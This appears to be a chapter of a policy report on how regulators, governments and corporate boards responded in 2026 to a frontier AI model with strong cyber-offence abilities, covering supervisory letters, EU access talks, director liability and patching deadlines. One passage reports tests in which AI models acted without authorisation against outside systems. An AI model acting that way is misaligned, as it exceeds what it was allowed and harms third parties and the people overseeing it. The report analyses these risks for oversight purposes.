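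New York's Department of Financial Services issued two letters with a similar disclaimer. According to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance* (2026), the department nevertheless told firms to evaluate whether their existing security programmes were still adequate. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, said the department encouraged firms to go beyond the minimum in Part 500, the state's cybersecurity regulation, when risk is unusually high. Greenberg Traurig, in *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks*, read the letters as a preview of what examiners would ask. A bank can lawfully ignore such advice but may then have to explain itself to an examiner, so the advice is closer to a requirement than the disclaimers suggest.

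The ECB made the clearest new demand. Claudia Buch, who chairs its Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the euro area's most important banks. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October, with concrete measures, resources, named responsibilities and a timetable. Supervisors would discuss each plan with the bank, monitor its progress and compare plans across banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already imposed the underlying duties, but the plan and its deadline were new.

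Buch also gave the banks some relief by postponing an annual questionnaire on IT risk from September to February 2027 and offering to consider changes to inspections case by case. AFME, a lobby group for financial firms in Europe, wanted the questionnaire dropped and inspections and simulated attacks delayed, arguing that all three compete for the specialists who have to fix the flaws. The argument is self-interested but probably right about the specialists. Delaying simulated attacks seems harder to justify, since they show whether the fixes work.

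The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, published a warning on the same day as Buch's letter. It had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026).

Hong Kong's approach relied more on new institutions. In *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026), the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) told banks to reassess their defences on the assumption that attacks would become faster and larger. It also told banks that had decided against an extra, isolated backup of their data to reconsider. The HKMA set up a task force to share intelligence and announced a framework for testing how well banks recover once an attacker is inside, with a first trial planned for late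 2026. On the same day, the city's securities regulator sent a circular to the firms it regulates, according to Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

Mythos was only one reason for these responses. APRA (2026), Australia's prudential regulator, named the model in its letter to industry but based most of the letter on a review of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025. The review found that boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and were still building the knowledge of AI they needed to challenge management. The letter would probably have gone out in some form without Anthropic's announcement. In it, APRA threatened stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that failed to manage AI risks. Ashurst, a law firm, dates the letter to 30 April and reports that ASIC,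 the markets regulator, followed on 8 May by telling firms not to wait for advanced AI tools before improving their defences.

Singapore was the quickest to issue written advice. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) cited Mythos and GPT-5.4-Cyber, an OpenAI model for defensive security work, according to Waystone's *MAS Advisory on AI-Driven Threats* (2026). MAS recommended temporary protections for flaws that had no fix yet, and backups that nobody can alter. In July, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) announced a joint taskforce whose members had been meeting since May (MAS and ABS, 2026).

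| Issuer | Date | Days after 7 April | Main addition to existing rules | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAS, Singapore | 17 April | 10 | Recommendations only | Waystone |
| APRA, Australia | 30 April | 23 | Expectations of boards on AI, with a threat of enforcement | APRA |
| ASIC, Australia | 8 May | 31 | A call for urgent improvement | Ashurst |
| UK authorities | 15 May | 38 | None intended | FCA, Bank of England and Treasury |
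| New York | 21 May | 44 | Advice to exceed the minimum at times of high risk | Alston & Bird |
| HKMA, Hong Kong | 2 June | 56 | A task force and a planned recovery test | HKMA |
| ECB, euro area | 7 July | 91 | An action plan due by 31 October | Buch |
| EU supervisory authorities | 31 July | 115 | Examples of measures, with no new requirements | European Supervisory Authorities |

The most specific demand took three months to appear. By then Buch could have cited several independent tests, but her letter mentions none. It refers to guidance from other agencies and describes the change as a long-term shift that does not depend on any single tool. This makes the advice less dependent on Anthropic's claims being accurate, but it also makes it hard to say what evidence would lead the ECB to relax its demands.

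By the end of August, officials were worried about AI models acting without authorisation as well as about hackers. After tests in which models had done this against outside systems, Bailey wrote to the G20 countries that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (Alexander Martin, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, 2026). In October, the Fed, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) were asking US banks how they limit, monitor and shut down their own AI agents, and whether they used Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

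On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for such questions. OCC (2026) covers banks' use of AI in areas such as lending, payments and fraud detection, and calls AI "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for it. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* observed that US bank regulators had left generative and agentic AI out of their revised model-risk guidance in April, the month of the Treasury meeting. The new framework filled some of that gap for examiners but set no requirements for banks.

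### How a private briefing works, and where it fails

A private briefing is fast because officials don't have to draft a rule or prove that anyone has broken one. Bank chief executives take it seriously because the officials warning them also supervise their banks. A chief executive who hears Powell describe a threat can expect Fed examiners, who know the banks well, to ask about it later. Officials can also discuss weaknesses that they could not safely publish. Briefing chief executives directly is useful because they can move money and staff in a way that a head of security often can't.

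The Bank of England openly prefers this style. It has not set banks public deadlines, and the official presenting its Financial Stability Report in July said the work was "not about issuing edicts" but about "getting in a room", Canepa reported for Reuters.

Those who don't attend such a meeting learn less. Smaller US banks had to rely on press reports two days later to learn of the warning, though it applied to much of the software they also used. Even the banks that attended had nothing in writing to show whether they had received information or an instruction, and neither Bessent nor Powell publicly stated a legal basis for the meeting.

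Other supervisors have shown that officials can disclose a meeting while keeping its details confidential. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, published the government's answer to parliament, which said that MAS had convened the heads of major financial institutions. *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* (Oh, 2026) dates the parliamentary questions to 5 May. The HKMA made closing information gaps an explicit aim of its task force and promised to share the main findings with the whole industry. In Australia, APRA and ASIC held nine roundtables in June and July with more than 380 organisations, then published a summary, *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026). Participants said that Anthropic's blog post had been a "crystallising moment" for many boards, which suggests that a public document had done some of what officials use private briefings to do.

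### A proposal for rules on briefings

In *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Cornell Law School master's student Ovais Rehman Shah argues that the informality of the April meeting leaves banks legally exposed. Under Delaware law, directors are expected to maintain a system that brings serious risks to the board, and to act on red flags. No court has decided whether a spoken warning from the Treasury Secretary counts as a red flag. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires public companies to disclose material cyber risks, and their lawyers may have to judge what is material without knowing exactly what officials said. Shah also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could call a bank's security unreasonable if the bank had ignored the warning. This is the weakest argument because the commission has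 no jurisdiction over banks, though bank regulators can enforce the same section of the law.

Shah wants the Treasury, the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC to issue joint guidance with CISA. A supervisory letter would be enough, without the public consultation that a formal rule requires. It would have four parts:

- The agencies would say in advance what normally justifies a briefing. There should be a credible technical assessment that a model far exceeds earlier ones at finding or exploiting flaws, evidence that it has done so on software in use at supervised firms, and a finding that ordinary channels are inadequate. The agencies could still call a meeting in other circumstances.
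- Chief executives would have to attend in person. The list would include at least the systemically important banks, other financial firms with that status, and major energy and healthcare organisations.
- The agencies would send everyone who attended a written summary within a set period. It could stay confidential under the bank examination privilege, which protects communications between banks and their supervisors.
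- Each organisation would pass the summary to its board's risk committee, document its response and include the findings in its regular cyber risk assessments.

Officials may object that courts can order the release of written records, and that a summary would limit their options next time. Shah replies that staying silent only leaves the interpretation to each bank's lawyers. This had already begun by 15 April, when Sullivan & Cromwell sent out its advice based on news reports and acknowledged that none of the measures it recommended was new.

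The proposal would supply the missing record without delaying the meeting, since the summary comes afterwards. It would do less to reduce unequal access to information, because only attendees receive the summary. It is also unclear how a privilege designed for bank supervision would protect a document sent to a hospital group or a power company. Shah does not say that the technical assessment must come from someone other than the developer, so Anthropic's own briefing might have been enough to justify the April meeting.

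Written records of banks' weaknesses are valuable to attackers. On 16 July the three US bank regulators promised to notify affected banks of any material breach of confidential supervisory information within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevented them from doing so (Federal Reserve, 2026).

### The Senate letter

In a letter to Bessent on 3 June, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained that he had "merely convened a meeting" and asked Anthropic for access to the model (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's technology. Warren objected mainly that the administration was at the same time weakening the people and powers that could make banks act on the warning. She cited a plan to cut the Fed's supervision staff by 30% and the loss of almost a third of CISA's workforce.

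Her most interesting point is about a rule that the OCC and FDIC had proposed in October 2025. The rule would narrow the definition of an "unsafe or unsound" practice, which bank regulators can act against. Examiners would have to show that a weakness was likely to cause material harm to a bank's finances; possible or plausible harm would no longer be enough. This would be hard to show for a software flaw that nobody has yet exploited, which is the kind of flaw Bessent and Powell had warned about. Under the proposal, poor cybersecurity could still qualify as unsafe or unsound.

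Warren had already opposed the administration's bank deregulation. The cuts she listed began before Mythos, so they are not evidence that officials took the model lightly. She also held Treasury responsible for decisions at formally independent agencies, arguing that it coordinates their agenda, and she did not say how many of the departing examiners worked on cyber risk. But her criticism doesn't depend on any of this, because a supervisor who warns a bank still needs staff to check months later what the bank has done.

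She asked eight questions, including whether Mythos had changed Treasury's advice on the proposed rule, and requested answers by 16 June. According to the Senate Banking Committee, she wrote again on 8 June, calling the president's new AI order too weak because it left model reviews optional, and asked Bessent to testify. No Treasury reply seems to be public. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that she later urged the regulators to scrap the policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

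## Warning letters and requests for access in the UK and the EU

Bessent and Powell warned a handful of banks in private. Two British ministers warned every business in their country in an open letter, and could cite a government test. Officials in Brussels had no model to test and spent the spring asking Anthropic for access to one.

### How the warning changed as officials passed it on

By mid-April UK AISI had published its test of Mythos Preview. It called the model "a step up" in a field already improving quickly, and explained why its simulated networks were easier targets than real ones. On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote an open letter to business leaders. The letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), described the model as "substantially more capable" at cyber offence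 than any AISI had assessed before.

Six days later, Natalie Black, a director at the communications regulator Ofcom, wrote to the companies it oversees and cited the same evaluation. *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026) described Mythos as only "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities, but also called this "a clear escalation". A telecoms executive who read both letters could reasonably have been unsure which assessment to accept.

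Neither adverb comes from AISI's post. AISI had reported "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag tasks and "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks, so Black's adverb roughly fits the first result and the ministers' fits the second. More importantly, neither letter mentioned that the test networks had no defenders, though Black's did link to AISI's post.

By not mentioning that the model had beaten only weak defences, the ministers also lost their best argument for getting companies to fix theirs.

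Kendall and Jarvis wrote that, by AISI's assessment, "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. AISI's published estimates, which The Decoder gives as eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, covered only the length of cyber tasks. Doubling every 4.7 months means growth of about sixfold in a year, while doubling every four months means eightfold. The ministers may have had a newer figure from AISI, but a reader of the letter would have thought that AI in general was improving at this rate, which AISI had not measured.

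The ministers took AISI's message, first posted for people who follow AI testing, to companies of every size. Black could go further because the companies Ofcom wrote to already have legal security duties. Ofcom expected them to assess the risks from frontier models and act on them, and promised to check on progress. ISPreview's *Ofcom Asks UK Telecoms Providers to Asses Security Risks of Frontier AI* (2026) reported that communications providers and "operators of essential services" received identical letters, and gave power and water companies as examples of the second group. Those examples are probably wrong, because other regulators oversee power and water, and Ofcom's essential services are digital ones, such as internet exchanges.

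Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote separately in the Financial Times and on the centre's website, and was more balanced than the ministers. In the website post, quoted in The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*, he predicted that AI would expose organisations with poor security but argued that its ability to find flaws could ultimately help defenders. A week later, in an interview reported in *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (Manthorpe, 2026), Horne called models like Mythos "warning shots" and urged organisations to act with "10 times urgency". He also said that AI was not currently a national security threat because the models were "not finding new attacks", a remark more useful than either letter to someone deciding how much to spend on security.

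British officials handled a later warning from AISI more carefully. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might outpace people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he read out AISI's conclusion, including its caveat, "though remain highly uncertain". He also asked AISI to publish the letter containing that conclusion, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, so anyone could compare the letter with what he read out.

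### What the ministers asked for

Kendall and Jarvis were open about how ordinary their advice was. The steps against AI-driven attacks, they wrote, were the same as those against any other attack. They made three requests:

- Boards should discuss cyber risk at their next meeting if they had not done so recently, rehearse their response to a serious incident, and use the Cyber Governance Code of Practice, which sets out what directors should do about cyber risk.
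- Companies should get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that dates from 2014 and covers basic protections, and should build its requirements into their supply chains.
- Companies should follow the NCSC's advice and join Early Warning, a free service that tells organisations about possible attacks on their networks.

The UK government's *Ministerial letter on cyber security* (2025), dated 13 October, had already covered all three schemes six months before Mythos became public knowledge. It asked companies to make cyber risk a priority for the board under the same code, join Early Warning and require Cyber Essentials of their suppliers. The letter went to companies in the FTSE 100 and FTSE 250 share indexes and some other large firms.

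The April letter was new mostly in its audience and the reason for writing. The ministers also addressed small businesses, and pointed them to a simpler NCSC toolkit and to free insurance for small organisations with a certificate. They told companies to plan for rapid improvement in AI over the next year, but did not say how this plan should differ from an ordinary one. They could, for example, have suggested a shorter deadline for installing security updates, as some financial supervisors soon did.

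The October signatories, who included Horne and the head of the National Crime Agency, asked each company to confirm receipt and name a senior contact. The April letter was weaker in this respect because Kendall and Jarvis did not ask for a reply. That is understandable in a letter to millions of businesses, but it left the government with no direct way of knowing which of them had acted.

### Did companies act on it?

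Cyber Essentials provides the best evidence, because a certificate lasts 12 months and the government counts how many are issued. In the year to March 2025, the scheme issued 37,298 standard certificates and 11,950 at the higher Plus level, which adds an independent technical audit. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* reports that the total grew 19% from the previous year. *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), an analysis of official data by the security vendor CyberSmart, gives 46,245 standard and 15,185 Plus certificates for the year to June 2026.

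The combined total therefore rose 25%, from 49,248 to 61,430. The two periods are 15 months apart, so this is about 19% a year, the same rate as before either letter. Only the last 11 weeks of the second period came after the April letter, and a jump that late could easily be missed in an annual total. More than eight months of the period came after the October letter, and growth does not seem to have sped up after that one either.

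Coverage was lowest among the companies that the April letter was the first to address. CyberSmart compared the number of certificates with the number of businesses that have employees, and found that certificates covered about 52% of large employers, 7.4% of small firms and 1.4% of the very smallest.

The other two requests are harder to check. Burges Salmon's *Security Minister urges UK businesses to strengthen cyber resilience* put Early Warning's membership at over 13,000 organisations in October 2025, but there seems to be no later figure for comparison. The ministers had written in October that more than 90% of boards already regarded cyber security as a critical priority. If so, lack of board interest was never the main difficulty. The Record noted that officials had been recommending the same basic measures for years and that companies still applied them unevenly.

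### The Commission asks for a model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, was in a weaker position because its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, had held talks with Anthropic but had no access to Mythos. The office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament committee on 6 May that "our analysis of the model" had found significant capabilities. Since the office could not run the model, that analysis must have relied on what Anthropic and outside testers had said. Anthropic declined to attend the hearing, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

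In May, thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. OpenAI offered the Commission its own cyber-capable model, as LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed". Officials then planned a trip to San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for access in person, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

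That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) broke the news on 1 June. Foo reported for Reuters that Regnier confirmed only "productive meetings" and "potential future access" that day. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including how ENISA would keep the model secure.

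This took more than three months. The US restrictions of 12 June complicated the talks, and foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain even after Washington eased the restrictions. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). That was 156 days after Anthropic's first announcement. ENISA still did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to selected partners nine days earlier.

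OpenAI was much quicker. ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which was not putting its model on general sale as OpenAI was.

### What the AI Act allowed in June, and what it allows now

The EU's AI Act had imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but on 1 June 2026 the AI Office could not yet enforce them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the office could engage with companies only informally until 2 August. Anthropic was therefore legally free to refuse when the Commission asked for access to Mythos that spring. The company had signed the EU's code of practice, but the code is voluntary.

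Since 2 August, the European Commission has had three main powers over these companies, mostly exercised through the AI Office. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. Under Article 93, it can require a company to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict a model or take it off the market. The most important power here is in *Article 92*, which allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself or have independent experts do so, and the Commission to request access for that purpose, including to source code.

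Before evaluating a model under Article 92, the AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives. It can evaluate a model only to check whether the company is complying with the act, if the documents it has obtained are not enough, or to investigate Europe-wide risks from the most capable models. Its request for access must state the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the act, became law by late July and left the AI Office's power to evaluate models in place.

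The Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 to get access to Mythos 5. Regnier credited "constructive engagement", and the model went to ENISA, whereas Article 92 gives the AI Office the power to evaluate models. Anthropic knew during the last weeks of the talks that the Commission could by then make a formal demand, and this may have helped. The Next Web notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure produced the agreement. Until it does, other developers can't tell how long they may delay giving the EU access.

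### Testers without powers, and powers without testers

Britain got its answer sooner because it already employed people who could test the model, and Anthropic had let them. AISI's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of its US counterpart, going by figures in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The EU's AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and warns that few outside experts are qualified to do the testing for them. The office's right to inspect source code is of limited use if it has no staff free to read the code.

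Yet the British test made little difference to the advice. At the May hearing Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official who had no access to Mythos, told lawmakers that Europe must not "forget to do the basics". Kendall and Jarvis, who had AISI's results, had said much the same. Basic security is worth having whether a model is slightly or greatly better than the last one, so the advice did not depend on the measurement. A test matters much more when a government has to decide whether to restrict a model, because a restriction has greater drawbacks and the right decision depends on the size of the danger.

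AISI's advantage also proved fragile, because the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days, and argues that AISI should expand its other work, such as setting requirements for private testing firms. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the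 latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Parliament could give AISI a legal right of access like the Commission's, but that might not have given it access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had told AISI that no organisation outside the US had the model. The AI Act applies to models that companies put on the EU market, so even the Commission would probably struggle to demand access to one that its developer, or the US government, had kept in the US.

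## Company boards, legal and compliance departments

British ministers had written to every business in the country and supervisors had told banks what they expected, but each company still had to decide what to do about Claude Mythos Preview. Most companies do not develop frontier models and had no access to this one, but they were exposed because someone could use it to attack the software they run. Many also used Anthropic's other models, which became a separate problem in June.

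### How an announcement reaches the board

A hypothetical manufacturer, incorporated in Delaware and listed on the New York Stock Exchange, has engineers in several countries. On 7 April its security chief reads Anthropic's announcement. She can find out within hours whether the manufacturer runs the software Anthropic named and has installed the fixes, but she can't check the thousands of flaws Anthropic has not described. Her note to the board's risk committee therefore separates what others have confirmed from what only Anthropic claims.

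The committee asks what the company would do differently if the claim were true. Management answers in a board paper that gives a recommendation, its cost and the risks that would remain. The directors might approve money for faster patching and agree to leave some old factory machines as they are until they are replaced next year. The minutes record the decision and the reasons for it. *Board and management briefing*, a note by Bloch, Guyot and colleagues from the law firm Allens, calls this a "defensible record" in case of a lawsuit or an investigation.

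Boards are often less thorough in practice. Georgia CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) reported that 95% of security chiefs regularly update their boards, but that directors mostly just listen. Ashurst's *Frontier cyber AI* said that board reports on software flaws are too often "a set of indistinguishable traffic lights and metrics".

Directors tend to respond to an announcement before anyone knows whether it is true. This is sensible, because an hour's discussion takes little time and the first measures are usually worth taking whether or not the claim holds up. Proof could take months to arrive. CAISI's figures on how well Mythos Preview builds exploits came out three months after the announcement. If attackers break in during those months, shareholders and regulators will ask why the board ignored a widely reported warning.

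Many directors are also poorly placed to judge the matter themselves. Gartner (2025) surveyed 330 non-executive directors and found that only 10% were strongly confident in the value of cybersecurity spending. Directors this unsure about their own company's spending will probably give a lot of weight to outside signals, including the questions they expect from regulators. Ashurst told Australian clients on 15 April to prepare for such questions, two weeks before the prudential regulator wrote to the industry.

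These are good reasons to hold a meeting and check the obvious things, but much weaker reasons to start an expensive programme, because its value depends on how large the threat is.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the Court of Chancery hears disputes about directors' duties. A Caremark claim, named after the court's 1996 ruling, is a claim that directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or consciously ignored red flags the system raised.

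Shareholders who sue directors for failing to oversee a company, in what is known as a Caremark claim, have to show bad faith. This means roughly that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Carelessness is not enough, and neither is gross negligence at the many companies whose charters protect directors from paying damages for it. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety before a listeria outbreak. A trial of a Caremark claim ended in late March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called it the first such trial but still expected the directors to win.

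The most useful precedent on hacking is the SolarWinds case, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in 2022. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds's software updates, affecting up to 18,000 customers. According to the complaint, the full board did not discuss cybersecurity in the two years before the company discovered the attack, though one committee had heard a briefing. The shareholders cited warnings from government agencies and private companies.

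The court dismissed the claim anyway. It held that the warnings were not "positive law" (binding legal rules) and that the committee's briefing was "an instance of oversight". It called cybersecurity "mission critical" for online service providers, but left open whether Caremark covers business risks when the company has broken no law. A year earlier, the court had also dismissed claims over the theft of data on 500 million Marriott guests, as Troutman Pepper's *Delaware Court of Chancery Highlights Seriousness of Cybersecurity Concerns* (2021) reported.

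Anthropic's announcement was a similar kind of warning, so a Delaware director who ignored it would probably not be liable for that alone. Two 2026 rulings by the Delaware Court of Chancery support this. In a case about a failed investment, the court held that red flags must be evidence of lawbreaking that directors actually knew about, and that boards need not detect fraud at other companies (Sultanian, 2026, *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*). In August, it dismissed a claim over the panel that blew out of a Boeing airliner in 2024, writing, "General risks are not 'red flags' of a specific corporate trauma."

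A public warning matters more when directors also know something damaging about their own company. Suppose the law requires a company to fix serious security flaws promptly, and its security chief tells the board that it isn't doing so. The directors have read that attackers may now exploit such flaws within days, but they put the work off for a year to save money. They would start to resemble the directors in a 2025 case about Regions Bank. According to Yim, Cohen and Weiden's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, the court in that case accepted that several weaker warnings could together amount to a red flag, and that taking a year and a half to end unlawful practices could suggest bad faith.

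Some advisers have made directors' legal position sound worse than it is. Chambers, a legal directory, republished a law firm's article saying that courts increasingly refuse to dismiss claims over cybersecurity oversight. In support, the article cites only Caremark and a case about an ice-cream maker, neither of which involved hacking. The usual advice to keep good minutes is sounder. Boeing's directors got a shareholder claim dismissed largely because the shareholders' 95 pages of allegations described routine reports to the board, which the court took as a sign that oversight was working, according to Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*.

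### When an incident becomes foreseeable

Outside Caremark, the legal test is often whether a company took reasonable steps against a harm it could have foreseen. An incident is foreseeable if a sensible company in the same position would have expected something like it. A public warning matters more under this test than under Caremark because it limits how long a company can plausibly claim surprise. Ashurst was already calling AI-assisted attacks "reasonably foreseeable" eight days after Anthropic's announcement. After two Australian regulators had sent letters, Bloch and colleagues told companies that they were "on notice".

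A company that foresees a danger is not obliged to do everything possible about it. Ashurst pointed out that regulators do not expect companies to be immune from attack, and that nobody can patch every system every day. What counts as reasonable changes with the threat, so a patching schedule that was acceptable in March might no longer have been acceptable by June.

Directors' personal legal risk depends on the jurisdiction. Australia's markets regulator, ASIC, can take directors to court for carelessness, and the law firm Ashurst cites a 2026 judgment, ASIC v Bekier, as showing that directors must question what management tells them. Directors of Delaware companies have much more protection, though the company itself may still have to answer to regulators and customers.

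### What advisers told boards

Advice to boards appeared quickly and was fairly uniform. On 27 May, the magazine of the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) published *What Mythos-Class Capabilities Mean for the Boardroom* (McManus and Pollard, 2026), which lists ten questions for management. Bloch and colleagues listed 20. Covington, a US law firm, set out steps for legal teams in June. *What Corporate Boards Need to Know and Do About Anthropic's Mythos*, by Zukis and Webb, makes only three recommendations, mostly about whether a company can fix flaws as fast as AI finds them.

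Much of this, like the ministers' and supervisors' advice, was ordinary cybersecurity practice. The table separates the ordinary part from what the new AI abilities added.

| Subject | Ordinary practice | What new AI abilities add | Source of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Fix the most dangerous flaws first | Shorter deadlines, and capacity for many more flaws at once | Zukis and Webb |
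| Suppliers | Check their security and require notice of breaches | Ask which suppliers are in Project Glasswing and how its fixes will reach customers | Bloch and colleagues |
| Incident drills | Rehearse an attack with senior staff | Rehearse decisions at the speed of an AI-driven attack | Covington |
| Insurance | Check limits and exclusions | Prepare for insurers to ask about patching speed and defensive AI tools | McManus and Pollard |
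| Disclosure | Keep statements about risk accurate | Decide whether a flaw found by AI requires notice before anyone exploits it | Bloch and colleagues |
| Security testing | Test the company's own systems | Stop AI tools from scanning or attacking someone else's network by mistake | Bloch and colleagues |

The advisers differed more on tone and urgency. McManus and Pollard wrote that "Patch Tuesday", the traditional monthly date for software updates, had become "patch half-past-the-hour". This is hard to reconcile with Ashurst's view that even patching everything daily is impossible. They also told directors that Mythos "is not a hacking tool" but a system for discovering flaws. That is nearly the opposite of what the evidence shows, since the model's clearest lead was in building exploits.

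Lawyers also advise companies on what to document and what to keep privileged. Bloch and colleagues recommend recording how the company decides which flaws to fix first. Covington suggests holding drills under legal privilege, which can keep the discussion out of a later lawsuit. People speak more freely about weaknesses when an opponent's lawyer won't read the transcript, but the written record may then make the company look better than it is.

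Many of these advisers sell what they recommend. Ashurst published its note jointly with its own risk-consulting business. Pollard is a partner at Control Risks, which advises companies on digital risk and helps fund the NACD. Zukis runs a business for directors with an interest in technology. Larkin and colleagues' alert on the Boeing ruling carries a notice that some state laws treat it as advertising.

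In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency responsible for cyber defence, and the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) published guidance for boards that partly supports the law firms' advice. It also recommends quicker fixes, closer checks on suppliers and rehearsals, but does not mention insurance or records for use in litigation. These may still be worth a board's time, but they matter more for who pays after an attack than for preventing one. The AICD was fairly reassuring in its own *Government bodies and regulators sound warnings on developments in Artificial Intelligence*, stating that existing defences still work against AI-enabled attacks when companies implement them properly.

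### A 30-day deadline and a five-day exploit

Suppose the invented manufacturer has to fix 40 critical flaws a month and usually takes the full 30 days its policy allows for each. Working exploits used to appear about 25 days after a fix came out, and the security chief now expects them after five. The shorter estimate is plausible because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Mythos Preview's attacks in the ExploitBench test started from that same information.

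Each flaw is now open to a known attack for 25 days, up from five. Across a month's 40 flaws, total exposure has risen from 200 days to 1,000. Yet the report to the board looks the same, because the company still fixes 100% of critical flaws on time.

The company sets deadlines for fixing the flaws based on what an attacker could reach. Six are in systems connected directly to the internet and must be fixed within two days. Ten are in important internal systems and must be fixed within seven days. The other 24 keep the 30-day limit, with temporary protections such as switching off the affected feature. The company could fix everything within two days, but hurried updates can do serious damage themselves. For example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike affected 8.5 million computers in July 2024.

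Total exposure falls only from 1,000 days to 620 (10 flaws exposed for two days each, and 24 for 25 days each). But most of the benefit comes from the six flaws that outsiders can reach directly, whose exposure falls from 150 days to zero.

**Staffing.** If a company has 40 flaws to fix each month and each fix takes ten hours, three engineers working 160 hours a month can do the 400 hours of work. But a two-day deadline also applies on weekends, and three people can't be on call all the time, so the company has to train staff from other teams or pay an outside firm. If AI tools triple the number of flaws, the work rises to 1,200 hours a month and needs eight engineers. With only three, the backlog would grow by 72 flaws a month. Zukis and Webb think directors should ask about this capacity to fix flaws above all.

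The report to the board now needs to replace its single percentage with figures showing how long the slowest fix on an internet-facing system took and whether the backlog is growing. It also needs to list the flaws that the company has decided not to fix yet, with the name of whoever accepted each risk and the date that permission expires. Directors can use this information to choose between hiring engineers, retiring old systems and accepting more risk.

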